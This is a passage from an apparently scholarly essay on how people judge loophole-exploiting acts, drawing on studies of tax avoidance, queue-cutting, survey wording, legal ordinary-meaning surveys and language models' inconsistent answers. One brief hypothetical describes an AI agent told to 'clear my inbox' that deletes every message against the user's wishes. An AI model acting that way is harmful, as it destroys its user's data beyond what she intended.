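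These figures also make a ceiling effect a less likely explanation. If defiance in the moral stories had seemed so bad that its ratings reached the top of the scale, they should have risen much less than the ratings for compliance, but they rose almost as much.

The loopholes also differ in how much of what the speaker wanted actually happens. Omar at least leaves the kitchen, which may earn him some leniency, but when Finn swaps one package for another, the neighbour is still missing a package.

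The two cases also differ in who the victim is. Omar's housemate wants peace for herself and can forgive him, while Finn's friend is speaking up for an absent neighbour and has no right to forgive the theft for them. People might expect less leniency for that reason alone, even if the package contained nothing of value.

The moral stories also differ from one another. A betrayal or a degrading act can be wrong without injuring anyone, so averaging it with a theft makes it harder to attribute the result to harm. Young and Saxe (2011) report that people judge different kinds of moral violations differently. Sweetman and McManus (2026), in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, re-examined such differences and concluded that mismatched stories explain only part of them. If so, intention may matter more in Finn's case than in a case of degradation,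 and a single average for "moral stories" would not show this.

Parece and colleagues propose replacing their division of stories into neutral and moral with a scale. One group would rate how serious a moral wrong each story contains, and another would judge the loopholes. This would show whether leniency shrinks gradually as the wrong gets worse. It wouldn't isolate the effect of harm, since the stories that people consider most wrong will usually be the most harmful too.

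### Separating harm from everything else

To test the effect of harm, a researcher would have to change only the harm in a story. The story of the teenager with the headphones is a good starting point because his loophole gives his mother nothing and he has no believable excuse that an extra detail could weaken.

Suppose the teenager's sister has a migraine. In half of the versions, she is in the next room and the music makes it much worse, and in the other half she has gone out. The teenager either knows about the migraine and thinks she is at home, or doesn't know she is ill. In each of these four combinations, he either uses the loophole or openly refuses to put the headphones on. The mother's request and her reason for it (she is trying to work, say) are the same in all eight versions.

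The researcher would first check that people expect less trouble for the loophole than for refusal when the sister is out and he doesn't know she is ill. If they don't, there is no leniency for the other versions to remove. If they do, the results of the other versions would depend on what removes that leniency.

| What removes the leniency | Where the gap between loophole and refusal should shrink |
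|---|---|
| Harm that actually happens | Whenever the sister suffers, even if he didn't know she was ill |
| Knowingly risking harm | Whenever he knows she is ill and thinks she is at home, even if she has gone out |
| Neither | Nowhere |

Another pair of versions could test whether a moral wrong matters when it causes no extra harm. The sister is out, but that morning the teenager promised his mother he wouldn't play music aloud. If breaking his promise removes as much of the leniency as hurting his sister does, then harm is not what the moral stories have in common.

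Different groups of participants should rate wrongness, blame and expected trouble. If Cushman's account extends to loopholes, the sister's suffering should affect blame more than wrongness, while the teenager's knowledge should strongly affect both. The design would also give more precise results for the same number of stories, because it would compare versions of the same story. Parece and colleagues had to compare one set of twelve stories with another, so some of the uncertainty in their results comes from the particular stories they wrote.

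### Similar losses, different verdicts on tax

Tax provides a rough natural version of the opposite experiment, in which the harm stays about the same and the wording changes. People can pay less tax legally, such as through loopholes (tax avoidance), illegally, such as by hiding income (tax evasion), or by moving a business abroad only to save tax (tax flight). All three reduce government revenue, so some economists have suggested analysing them together.

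*Everyday representations of tax avoidance, tax evasion, and tax flight* (Kirchler, Maciejovsky and Schneider, 2003) tested whether people in Austria see the three as equivalent. The 252 participants were tax officials, business students, business lawyers and small business owners. Each read a story about a person reducing their tax in one of the three ways, wrote down whatever came to mind, and marked each thought as positive, neutral or negative. The stories did not use the terms "avoidance", "evasion" or "flight". Afterwards, everyone rated the fairness of all three from 1 (unfair) to 9 (fair).

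| | Avoidance | Flight | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of positive and negative thoughts (−1 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.11 | −0.26 |
| Fairness (1 to 9) | 8.17 | 6.34 | 2.92 |

People associated avoidance with being legal, clever and a good idea, and evasion with fraud, risk and prosecution. Fairness ratings for the two differed by 5.25 points, or about two thirds of the scale. In the everyday stories, people expected a character who used a loophole to get into less trouble than one who openly defied someone, but the difference was only about a tenth of the scale.

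People can judge tax avoidance and tax evasion very differently even when the loss of revenue is similar, so harm alone can't explain how they judge tax loopholes. But the difference isn't necessarily due to wording. Someone who hides income has to deceive the tax office, whereas someone who avoids tax can declare everything, so the evader may look unfair because they lied. A fairer comparison would be with a taxpayer who admits they owe the money and refuses to pay it, which is the equivalent of a child saying "no".

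Some of the avoidance may not have involved a loophole either. Participants who read that story mentioned tax loopholes 23 times and the use of tax allowances 13 times. A government that creates an allowance to encourage pension saving wants people to claim it, so ratings of "tax avoidance" are likely to be more favourable than ratings of a scheme that the reader knows lawmakers never intended.

Tax flight is in some ways a better match. Kirchler and colleagues describe it as keeping to the letter of the law while undermining the policy behind it. Participants rated it 1.83 points less fair than avoidance, so people seem to judge a legal act less fair when it defeats the purpose of a tax. They may also have been thinking of the jobs that leave with the business, a harm that avoidance doesn't cause. Kirchler and colleagues classify flight as legal but immoral based on the associations, although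 its average fairness rating was above the middle of the scale.

Judgements of fairness also differed between groups. Tax officials considered all three ways of saving tax less fair than the other groups did, while small business owners were relatively favourable to tax flight. Among the lawyers, those who scored higher on a test of tax knowledge thought avoidance fairer, with a correlation of 0.56. *Taxpayers’ subjective concepts of taxes, tax evasion, and tax avoidance*, a later chapter describing three studies, also reports differences between occupations, with self-employed people holding less favourable views of taxes and the authorities.

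### When people may jump a queue

Research on queues shows in more detail which harms people count. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked when it is acceptable to cut in line. Someone who cuts in line breaks the wording of a rule, often without threatening its purpose, which is the opposite of exploiting a loophole. But the same considerations could affect how people judge both.

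One study used 25 scenarios set in queues at a deli, a bathroom and an airport security check. The analysis covered 301 people. In one scenario, a deli customer eating soup drops his spoon and wants another. In others, a customer wants to buy a soda, a traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes, and someone at the back of the bathroom queue needs to throw up. Each participant read the scenarios for one location and said whether the person could go to the front. Participants also rated how the people in the queue and the person cutting in would fare, from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off).

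The first factor that might matter is the queue's function. A deli queue decides who gets to buy food next, and the man with the soup isn't trying to buy any. Awad and colleagues think that a customer can usually get a glass of tap water without queueing but can't do the same for a soda, even if serving either would delay everyone equally. If they are right, people use the queue's purpose to distinguish between two acts that do the same harm.

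But function can't be the whole explanation. If people simply exempted anyone who didn't want the main service, they should have agreed almost unanimously about each scenario. Instead, approval varied by degrees, even among scenarios with the same function. Awad and colleagues also admit that people may disagree about what the main service is. Someone who thinks the deli queue is for access to the cashier will expect the man to wait for his spoon.

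Participants were also less likely to approve the worse off they thought the people in the queue would be. How much the person cutting in would gain had no detectable effect. This is surprising, because a traveller about to miss a flight gains far more than one with three hours to spare. Some participants thought that people who cut in gained little by it, and "better off" may poorly describe someone who has avoided vomiting on the floor.

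The verdict was most strongly related to a third rating, of how people would fare if everyone in the same situation cut in. A customer who cuts in to replace a dropped spoon delays the queue by a few seconds, and customers drop spoons too rarely for a general exception to do much damage. Someone who cuts in because they would rather not wait for a sandwich delays the queue only slightly longer, but if everyone like that went to the front, there would be no queue. Awad and colleagues call this way of thinking universalisation.

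These are correlations, and the same people supplied both the ratings and the verdicts, so someone who dislikes queue-jumpers may predict chaos to justify their disapproval. The order of the questions made no detectable difference in any of the 25 scenarios. This suggests that thinking about the consequences first didn't change people's verdicts, but it doesn't show which judgement people form first when nobody asks for either. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2025), a short summary of the published work, reports that a model with these factors predicts people's verdicts better than standard machine learning does.

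A related idea is that people imagine asking for permission. Awad and colleagues give the example of taking coffee grounds from a colleague's desk, which may be fine if you know she would agree because she will want some of yours one day. Levine and colleagues (2024) call the result of this imagined negotiation a "virtual bargain", and propose that people use it to judge whether they may break a rule. Most loopholes would fail this test badly. The girl with the tablet, for example, doesn't need to imagine a negotiation with her father, because he has just told her what he wants.

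Universalisation implies that people should condemn tax loopholes much more than tablet loopholes. If every child put the tablet on the table and kept watching, parents would soon learn to say "turn it off", and little harm would follow. If every taxpayer used the same loophole, the government could lose a great deal of money, even though each of them costs it almost nothing. Yet the Austrian participants gave tax avoidance a fairness rating of 8.17 out of 9. They may have been picturing allowances that the government is happy for everyone to claim. Or they may have assumed that everyone else was already using the loopholes, so a taxpayer who declined would only pay more than the neighbours.

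## How the survey question changes the verdict

The Austrians in Kirchler and colleagues' study gave tax avoidance 8.17 out of 9 for fairness. If they had been asked whether lawmakers would approve of it, they might have given a much lower number without having changed their minds. Several research groups have measured how much answers change when only the question differs, though mostly for ordinary rule-breaking rather than loopholes.

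### Describing a case and judging it

Suppose an apartment building bans large dogs. A researcher can find out whether people think a particular dog breaks the rule by asking "Is this dog large?" and working out the verdict from their answers, or by asking "Does this dog break the rule?" Answers to the first question are descriptive labels, because they describe a feature that the rule names, while answers to the second are normative labels, because they judge whether the rule has been broken.

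If a rule depends only on certain features, both methods should give the same verdicts. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented rules, each naming three features. Anything with at least one of the features broke the rule.

| Rule | Features that break it | Extra "violations" from descriptive labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
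| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in apartments | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative about race, religion or similar; threatening; obscene | Under 8 points |

For each rule, the researchers chose 2,000 photographs or comments in which at least one feature was arguably present. Twenty people described each item without seeing the rule. They answered yes or no about each feature, and the researchers counted a single "yes" as a violation. Another twenty judged each item after reading the rule. They said whether the item broke it and then marked which features justified their answer.

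In all four settings, people found fewer violations when they judged directly whether the rule was broken. The size of the gap depended heavily on the item. The two groups' verdicts showed a statistically significant difference for 37.8 per cent of the meals but only 3.5 per cent of the comments. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, the figure was 63 per cent.

The researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two tasks. They released the work in batches on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and blocked anyone who had done one task from doing the other for the same rule. The groups could therefore have differed depending on who was online. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for age and gender, which they knew for only some of the 3,373 participants.

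Part of the gap may come from combining three answers. If a person has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly saying "yes" to each of the three features, independently, they have a 27 per cent chance of wrongly producing a violation (1 − 0.9³). Someone who judges the rule as a whole makes only one decision. But Balagopalan and colleagues also found that people judging the rule reported 11 of the 12 features less often than people describing the items, which combining answers can't explain. The order of the questions weakens this evidence, because anyone who has just said that a dog is allowed will hesitate to add that it is large.

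In a check on part of the data, asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated the rule made no significant difference. Engelmann and colleagues also got closely matching verdicts from violation and compliance questions about acts that defeat only a rule's purpose. So whether a question asks people to describe or to judge matters much more than whether it is phrased positively or negatively.

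Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging whether a rule has been broken. On this view, people need more evidence to say that a dog breaks the rule than to say that it is large, because the owner may have to move if they wrongly find a violation, which is more serious than misdescribing the dog.

For loopholes, descriptive labels should yield fewer violations than people's direct judgments do, the reverse of the pattern for borderline dogs. A loophole keeps to the rule's wording, so anyone who checks only for the features the rule names will find none, and the researcher will record no violation. Yet when people judge such acts directly, about a quarter of them call the act a violation. The 2023 data can't test this prediction, because the researchers deliberately avoided features that depend on anyone's intentions.

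### Models trained on each kind of label

Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels, then tested them on new items that people had judged directly. Classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The loss in accuracy was about the same as from adding 20 to 40 per cent noise to the training labels or discarding at least half of the training data.

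Those classifiers were small and could only imitate the labels they learned from. Current language models can read the rule itself, so the size of the loss in 2023 is weak evidence about them. But they still don't reliably separate describing from judging. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, gave six language models 697 scenarios about pairs of equally qualified people who differed in characteristics such as race and gender. The researchers asked the models who was likely to get the better outcome, or who should.

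They then compared how often each model treated the two people equally under the two questions. A score of 0 means the question made no difference, and a positive score means the model more often treated the two people equally when asked what should happen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.55. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.14, or 0.02 when the prompt did not tell it to pick one person. In a simplified prompt, deleting one word could change a model's average by up to 0.46.

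"Descriptive" has a different meaning in that study, because the models were predicting an outcome rather than listing features. The contrast is closer to asking how annoyed an author will be versus asking whether an act was acceptable. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that language models are more punitive than people about breaches of social norms. The 2023 classifiers were similarly harsh, but the cause may be different.

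### One loophole, four questions

Omar's housemate tells him "no bouncing balls in the kitchen", and he keeps bouncing his ball in the living room. Suppose she wanted quiet and he knew it. A respondent could consistently answer that he followed her instruction, that his behaviour was unacceptable, that she will be only slightly annoyed because she is easy-going, and that she would not approve.

| Question | What can change the answer | Who has asked it about loopholes |
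|---|---|---|
| Did Omar follow the instruction? | Whether "the instruction" means her words or what she meant by them | Bridgers and colleagues asked people to tell loopholes from compliance and defiance, which is close |
| Was this acceptable? | The respondent's own view of what housemates owe each other | Parece and colleagues asked whether loopholes were permissible |
| How annoyed will she be? | Her temper, her mood, and whether she finds out | Bridgers and colleagues and Parece and colleagues asked how upset the speaker would be |
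| Would she approve? | What she wanted, and whether she would be content with what he did | None of them |

None of the questions to children in *Learning Loopholes* concerned approval either.

Annoyance is an unreliable substitute for disapproval because either can easily occur without the other. Suppose the housemate wanted to spare the neighbour downstairs but goes out before Omar starts bouncing the ball again. She never finds out, so she isn't annoyed, but she wouldn't approve. Or suppose she was only worried about the glasses in the kitchen. The thudding from the living room may irritate her, yet she may admit that he did everything she wanted.

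"Acceptable" has a different problem: respondents have to decide whose standards to use. One respondent may think that Omar can do as he likes in his own living room, while another may think that he should have respected her wishes, even if they agree completely about what she wanted. A respondent might also think that he was within his rights but still behaved badly, and would then have to choose which of these judgments to report.

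### When the right answer is missing

In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw used five similar stories to test whether people will say that a blameless person broke a rule. In one, Doreen wants to keep to the speed limit of 55 miles an hour, but her faulty speedometer shows 55 when she is doing 60.

In the first experiment, 153 people correctly answered questions about the facts, including the speed limit and Doreen's true speed. Only half of them agreed that there was any sense in which the character had acted incorrectly. In the second, the researchers asked 150 new participants whether the character broke the rules, and 56 per cent said yes. Those who said no were about as confident as those who said yes.

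People do acknowledge some rule-breaking. In a third experiment, a chess player with no clear excuse took 45 seconds over a move when the limit was 30, and 93 of 95 people said that he broke the rules. In later experiments, participants could answer that a blameless character had broken the rules "unintentionally", and almost all of them did. Turri and Blouw conclude that many people avoid a plain "yes" because it sounds like an accusation. Making the violation more harmful did not change how likely they were to avoid it.

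Doreen means to obey and fails, so she is almost the reverse of someone who exploits a loophole. But respondents judging Omar may also want an answer the survey doesn't offer, such as "he did what she said but ignored what she wanted." If they can only say whether he broke the rule, some may say yes to show that they disapprove. Struchiner and colleagues added a separate blame question and it barely changed such verdicts, which is evidence against this explanation. But their volunteers may have had little disapproval to express if the characters seemed to defeat the rule's purpose by accident.

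A rating scale lets people give intermediate answers, but the average can hide how those answers are spread. An average of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 could come from ten people who all chose 3 or 4, or from five who chose 1 and five who chose 6. If a researcher counts anything above 4 as a "yes", nobody in the first group counts as a yes, but half of the second group does. Balagopalan and colleagues similarly had to choose what share of people must call an item a violation before an automated system does the same. The gap between describing and judging persisted across a range of plausible cut-offs.

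### One case alone or two together

When people compare two acts directly, they reveal differences that separate ratings can miss. Parece and colleagues, for example, asked whether a loophole or open defiance would bring more trouble. Tanswell, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, based a whole study on such comparisons, using the ban on vehicles in the park. Participants saw pairs of possible vehicles and, depending on the condition, chose the better example of a vehicle, the worse violation of the sign, or the bigger nuisance in a park.

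Researchers can turn many such choices into a score for each item. In the usual model, the chance that people choose item A over item B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the two scores. If they are equal, people choose A half the time. If a is higher by 1, they choose A 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 per cent. Tanswell and colleagues found that both the wording of the ban and the intention behind it affected which violation people thought was worse. This agrees with earlier studies of rule-breaking, but comparing pairs ranks the items more finely than yes-or-no answers can.

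Such scores don't show how bad people think either act is. If people choose defiance over a loophole as the worse act 85 per cent of the time, they may think that both are disgraceful or that both are harmless. Researchers also have some control over the answer because they pick the alternative. Omar's move to the living room looks considerate compared with carrying on in the kitchen, but selfish compared with taking the ball outside.

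Showing people a case on its own doesn't remove the influence of comparison, because they supply their own. That may be why the preference for a rule's wording disappeared when Struchiner and colleagues showed each volunteer only one kind of case and didn't ask about blame.

### When respondents have to guess the purpose

If Omar's housemate gives no reason, respondents will guess different ones. Suppose 60 per cent assume that she wanted quiet and 40 per cent that she was protecting the glasses, and everyone thinks she would approve only if Omar respected her purpose. The survey will show a 60 to 40 split on whether she would approve, but the split comes from disagreement about why she spoke, not about loopholes.

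In their 2021 experiments, Bridgers and colleagues did not vary whether respondents knew the reason for a request, and neither did Parece and colleagues. In the closest test, which concerned ordinary rules, Balagopalan and colleagues told another group of describers what the features were for, such as deciding whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", but did not show them the rule. This group's answers still differed from those of people judging the rule. For meals and dogs, the extra information did not significantly change the descriptions.

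Knowing what a description is for doesn't necessarily lead people to judge. When they do judge, the purpose can matter a great deal, as it did when Bregant changed only the reason for the limit on library books. But Bregant gave a reason in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show what children would have assumed without one.

Small changes to a story may also shift the balance between wording and purpose. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) gave 115 people either published or rewritten versions of stories about four familiar rules. In the story about a restaurant that bans dogs, for example, a man with a naughty monkey became a woman with a squawking parrot. Everyone learned the rule's purpose. When the character broke the rule's wording, agreement that the character had broken the rule rose by 3.08 points in the published stories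 and 2.78 in the rewritten ones. The researchers had not predicted this small difference, and its p-value of 0.036 would be unremarkable among several tests, so it may be due to chance. But a survey that uses only one version of one story can't average out differences of this size.

### The order of the questions

Balagopalan and colleagues describe a 1970 experiment in which Simon and Mahan asked jurors to estimate how likely it was that a defendant had committed the crime. Jurors who gave this estimate before their verdict were less likely to find the defendant guilty. Other studies have found that people also revise their view of the facts to fit the verdict they are forming.

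With the simple rules about clothes, meals, dogs and comments, verdicts did not differ significantly between people who judged the rule first and people who marked the features first. Both questions were on one screen and the evidence was a single photograph or comment, so people had little time to build up a case for either side. Awad and colleagues also found no effect of order in their stories about cutting in line.

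Loopholes may be more like the trial, because people can easily change their view of what the author meant. Someone who has just called Omar's behaviour unacceptable may then decide that his housemate obviously wanted quiet. Bridgers and colleagues varied the order of their questions about trouble, upset and funniness from participant to participant, which stops one order from biasing the averages. To learn how much each answer affects the next, they would have to compare the orders.

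The order of the options strongly affects language models' answers. When Bhargava and colleagues had six models choose between identical candidates, all six favoured whichever came first. A researcher who always listed the loophole before open defiance could mistake this bias for a judgement about the loophole.

### What a question about approval needs

A survey about the author's approval has to name the author and ask for that person's view. It also has to say what the author asked for and why, what the other person knew, and what happened as a result. For Omar, it could read:

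> Omar's housemate asked him not to bounce balls in the kitchen because the noise disturbs the neighbour downstairs. Omar knew this. He moved to the living room, where the noise was just as loud for the neighbour. If his housemate knew all of this and had time to think about it calmly, would she approve of what he did?

The last sentence asks about her considered view, so respondents don't have to predict her temper or whether she will find out. The answer options should be "yes", "no", "in some respects" and "the story doesn't say enough". A separate question should ask whether respondents themselves think Omar acted acceptably, so that they don't have to express their own disapproval through their answer about her. Half of the respondents should get that question first, so that the researcher can check whether the order affects the answers.

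Other respondents should read versions in which Omar goes outside or openly refuses. Suppose 40 per cent say she would approve of the loophole. That result would be informative if only 5 per cent said she would approve of refusal, but would mean very little if 35 per cent did. The researcher should also use several stories and check that respondents understood the reason for each request.

When a survey states the reason for a rule, respondents can almost deduce the answer. Once they know that the housemate wanted to protect the neighbour and that the neighbour heard just as much noise, the survey mainly tests whether they read carefully. If the researcher leaves the reason out, it tests whether they can guess it. The question is most informative when respondents know what the rule's author wanted but those aims conflict. For example, people who know that John wants both clean floors and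 no arguments at the door can still disagree about whether he would let in a guest with brand-new shoes.

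## How surveys are used in law to settle what a text means

Lawyers surveyed the public about names and words long before psychologists began to study loopholes. Trademark owners use surveys to show that a rival's product confuses buyers, and legal scholars have proposed surveys for interpreting contracts and tried them on statutory language. These surveys ask respondents what something means to them, not whether a text's author would approve of what someone did, so lawyers have had to explain why the public's reading should count when it differs from the author's.

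### Trademarks, contracts and statutes

Suppose a new company sells batteries in a box that looks like a famous brand's, and the brand's owner sues. A researcher shows shoppers the new box and asks who they think makes the batteries. Some people will name the famous brand whatever they see, so a second group sees a box without the disputed features. If 30 per cent of the first group and 12 per cent of the second name the famous brand (these figures are invented), the researcher attributes the 18-point difference to the resemblance.

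This survey measures confusion among buyers, which is what trademark law protects them from. A box can confuse buyers whatever its designer intended. The trademark owner doesn't need to show that most buyers are confused, since a box that misleads 18 per cent of them still misleads many people.

In 2017, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Lior Strahilevitz proposed using surveys to interpret contracts. A court would show the disputed clause to a large, representative sample of people and adopt the reading that most of them chose. The idea suits consumer contracts best, because a company wrote the text and thousands of customers had no say in it. It is less suited to a contract between two firms that negotiated every clause and know things about the deal that the public doesn't.

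A study by Waldon and colleagues, described in *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of what such a survey would find. About 1,340 native English speakers in the United States judged 138 hypothetical insurance claims, with about 30 people judging each. In one, Belinda's policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Only 17 per cent of respondents said the policy covered the damage. A majority said the policy covered the loss in 84 of the 138 claims.

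Because the claims were hypothetical, they can't show how often the public agrees with courts. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, used real American cases that had depended on ordinary meaning, and found that language models predicted the public's consensus about as well as judges did. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of lay people in 78 per cent of Martínez's cases. If judges did about as well, they disagreed with the majority in roughly one case in five. This rate can't be extended to all legal texts, because people tend to settle disputes that have an obvious answer and leave the hard ones for judges.

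American judges also often read statutes by their ordinary meaning, which is often defined as what the words would communicate to ordinary people. Chief Justice John Roberts said at a Supreme Court hearing that polling 100 ordinary speakers of English would probably be the most useful way to settle such questions. *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022) describes a new line of research that takes a similar approach, checking whether ordinary people's answers match the rulings of textualist judges.

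### Testing dictionaries against people

Judges are more likely to consult a dictionary than a survey. Some also search large collections of texts to see how people use a word, a method lawyers call legal corpus linguistics. *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, 2020) examined whether either method gives the same answers as ordinary speakers.

Tobia's main comparison involved 201 lay people recruited online, 232 students from the law schools at Harvard, Yale and Columbia, and 96 of the roughly 700 American judges he had invited. Some participants in each group simply said whether each of 25 things, from a bus to a zip line, was a vehicle. Others decided from a dictionary definition, and the rest from data on how people use the word. For the last two sets, he replaced "vehicle" with an invented word so that participants couldn't use what they already knew about vehicles.

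Judges, students and lay people gave very similar answers. Judges were slightly more likely to call things vehicles, but legal training didn't resolve the hard cases, and all three groups split about evenly over whether a canoe is a vehicle. This is compatible with Hannikainen's finding that legal experts rely more on wording, because people can agree on what a word covers and still disagree about how much the wording should matter.

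Dictionaries often led people to apply a word more broadly than in these ordinary judgements, and usage data often led them to apply it more narrowly. Among judges who relied on their own understanding, 8 per cent called a pair of crutches a vehicle, compared with 32 per cent of those given a dictionary definition. Every judge who relied on their own understanding said that a bus is a vehicle, but 68 per cent of those given usage data did.

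To calculate error rates, Tobia had to decide what share of people must call something a vehicle before it counts as one. He tried three cutoffs. At the 50 per cent cutoff, for example, a bus counts as a vehicle, so the 32 per cent of judges who rejected it using usage data were counted as wrong.

| Share of judges who must call it a vehicle | Average error with a dictionary | Average error with usage data |
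|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29.9% | 30.3% |
| 75% | 43.3% | 22.8% |
| 90% | 50.8% | 20.5% |

Dictionaries and usage data do equally badly at the lowest cutoff, but usage data look much better at the highest. Fewer things count as vehicles under a stricter cutoff, which means more errors for people using a dictionary, who include too much, and fewer for people using usage data, who include too little. Tobia takes no position on which cutoff is right.

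Tobia also tested ten words, including "weapon", "labor" and "food", with 2,835 new participants. He summarises the error rates in his experiments as mostly 20 to 35 per cent, but for these ten words they were between 34 and 48 per cent, depending on the method and the cutoff. All of these rates are calculated by treating the survey answers as correct. They show that dictionaries predict survey results poorly, but a judge who doubts that surveys should decide cases could accept every figure and still use the dictionary.

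The survey answers also contain some noise. About 5 per cent of lay participants said that a vehicle is not a vehicle, presumably because they weren't paying attention. If 5 per cent of respondents accept a strange reading of a rule, it may be that none of them sincerely holds it.

### What these surveys would do to loopholes

One of Tobia's 25 items was a memorial truck much like Fuller's. Someone could call it a vehicle and still agree with Fuller that a ban on vehicles does not apply to it. A survey about a word's meaning leaves out the rule's purpose unless the researcher includes it.

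Ordinary-meaning surveys tend to close loopholes that depend on an unusual reading, but leave open those that depend on something the author forgot. The girl with the tablet, for example, exploits an ambiguity, but most people would probably reject her reading, so a court that followed the majority would rule against her. The loophole in the breath-test law is a gap, and no survey about the meaning of "alcohol" will make the law cover ecstasy.

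### Objections and replies

One objection is that the public may not understand a text as its author intended. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the Supreme Court held that Congress's 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work also protects gay and transgender employees. Few of the lawmakers who voted for the ban probably expected that. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* uses survey results to offer a new justification of the ruling. *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, also by Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, distinguishes between interpreting a statute from the "inside", by the rules of interpretation that lawmakers had in mind, and from the "outside", by the rules that guide an ordinary reader. A survey of the public can supply only the outside view.

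Words are usually good evidence of intention, because authors choose them to be understood, but they are poor evidence for loopholes, which exist because the author's words don't match what the author intended. A better defense of using surveys is that the public's reading should sometimes prevail even when the author meant something else, because that is fairer to the people who have to follow the text.

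A majority can also hide real disagreement about what a text means. If 55 per cent of English speakers accept a reading, a random poll of 100 of them will show only a minority in favour about 13 per cent of the time. This would almost never happen in a poll of 1,000, but 45 per cent of speakers would still read the text the other way. A court could require a larger majority, and Tobia mentions proposals of 60 or 67 per cent, but it would then need another way to decide cases that fall short. In insurance law, courts commonly resolve an ambiguity against the insurer that wrote the policy, so a split vote could decide the case by showing that the policy is ambiguous.

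Researchers who study loopholes could also use the size of the minority to measure how believable an excuse like Omar's is.

A third worry is that respondents lack context. Tobia compares two park rules, one banning "any and all vehicles" and the other banning "only cars, trucks, and other vehicles". Bicycles plausibly break the first rule but not the second, so asking people whether a bicycle is a vehicle can't settle both cases. Researchers can show respondents the whole rule, its purpose and the circumstances. For a contract between grain merchants, they can survey other grain merchants. But long documents tire people, and someone has to decide which facts to include.

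The party that pays for a survey would like to choose the question. An insurer could ask whether Belinda's paint was "water", while Belinda's lawyer could ask whether her bathtub was an "internal source". Both questions are about the policy, but they would probably get very different answers. Trademark litigation offers some protection, because the other side can criticise the questions, hire its own expert and run a rival survey. A judge can also give a badly designed survey little weight or exclude it. These safeguards depend on an opponent with the money and motive to object, which a company surveying the public about its own conduct doesn't have.

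### Fair notice, and instructions to machines

Law has a good reason to tolerate some difference between how the public reads a statute and what lawmakers meant by it. Courts can punish people who disobey a statute, and those people can't know what several hundred lawmakers had in mind beyond what the text tells them. Under the principle lawyers call "fair notice", people should be able to find out in advance what the law requires of them.

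Similar reasoning applies to insurance. Colorado Lawyer (2026) explains that Colorado courts give the words of a policy their plain and ordinary meaning, unless the policy expressly shows the parties intended otherwise. Experts in insurance contracts don't decide what the words mean. A customer buys a policy because of what it seems to promise, so it would be unfair for the insurer to rely later on a meaning that only its own lawyers knew.

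Fair notice matters less when both parties know what was meant. Tobia quotes an American ruling that gives a contract its ordinary meaning unless the parties "mutually intended and agreed to an alternative meaning". If two bakers have always used "a dozen" to mean thirteen, relying on a survey showing that the public thinks it means twelve would protect neither of them.

Fair notice is usually even less relevant to an instruction given to a machine. Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to "clear my inbox", wanting it to answer her messages, and it deletes them all. A survey might find that 40 per cent of people think "clear" means "empty". That would be a good reason for her to word her instruction more carefully, and perhaps not to blame the agent's developer. But the public doesn't have to obey her instruction, and she is available to say what she wanted, so the survey gives her no reason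 to be satisfied with an empty inbox.

Even in law, fair notice only protects people from penalties. A taxpayer who finds a loophole may keep the money because the text allowed it, but that doesn't mean the legislature wanted this, and it may close the loophole the following year. Similarly, the public's reading of an instruction may help decide whether a person deserves blame for how they followed it, but it doesn't show that the author wanted the result.

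The argument for fair notice is stronger when other people rely on the instruction. A shop might publish the rules that its AI system uses to handle refunds, including a promise to accept returns "within 30 days". If the system counts from the day of the order and most customers count from the day of delivery, those customers have much the same complaint as a policyholder with a misleading policy. A survey showing how customers read the promise would be good evidence that the shop had misled them, even if the system did what its designer intended.

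### Language models in place of respondents

Surveys take time and money, so some lawyers have suggested asking a language model instead. Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta did this in 2024, in a case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that models can usefully predict how ordinary people use words because they are trained on a wide range of writing, from novels to comment threads.

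Purushothama and colleagues tested this idea with the 138 insurance claims. They asked 15 models about each claim in nine ways, such as "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", the same question with "no or yes", and "do you disagree" that he is covered. If a model's judgment were stable, its verdict on a claim should have been the same all nine times, but this happened for only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same answer for all 138 claims.

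Some of the questions were confusing, particularly one that asked whether the model disagreed that someone was *not* covered. That question might confuse people too, but the human respondents weren't asked it, so the study doesn't show how much more consistent people would have been. Even after the researchers excluded the four question forms that most often produced an odd answer, the models were consistent in only a third of cases.

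GPT-4 matched people best. With the plain question, its probabilities accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in how many people found that the policy covered the loss, and they predicted the majority's verdict for 83 per cent of the claims. Always answering "covered" would have been right for 61 per cent. The 83 per cent figure is slightly too high, because the researchers used the human answers to set the probability that counted as a "yes". But only about 30 people judged each claim, so some of the majorities may have arisen by chance, which could have lowered the measured agreement. In Martínez's cases, GPT-4's agreement with lay people rose from 78 to 83 per cent when he counted only those with a clear majority.

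Some of GPT-4's mistakes were large. For example, its answer strongly favoured covering Belinda's paint damage, which five in six people thought her policy excluded.

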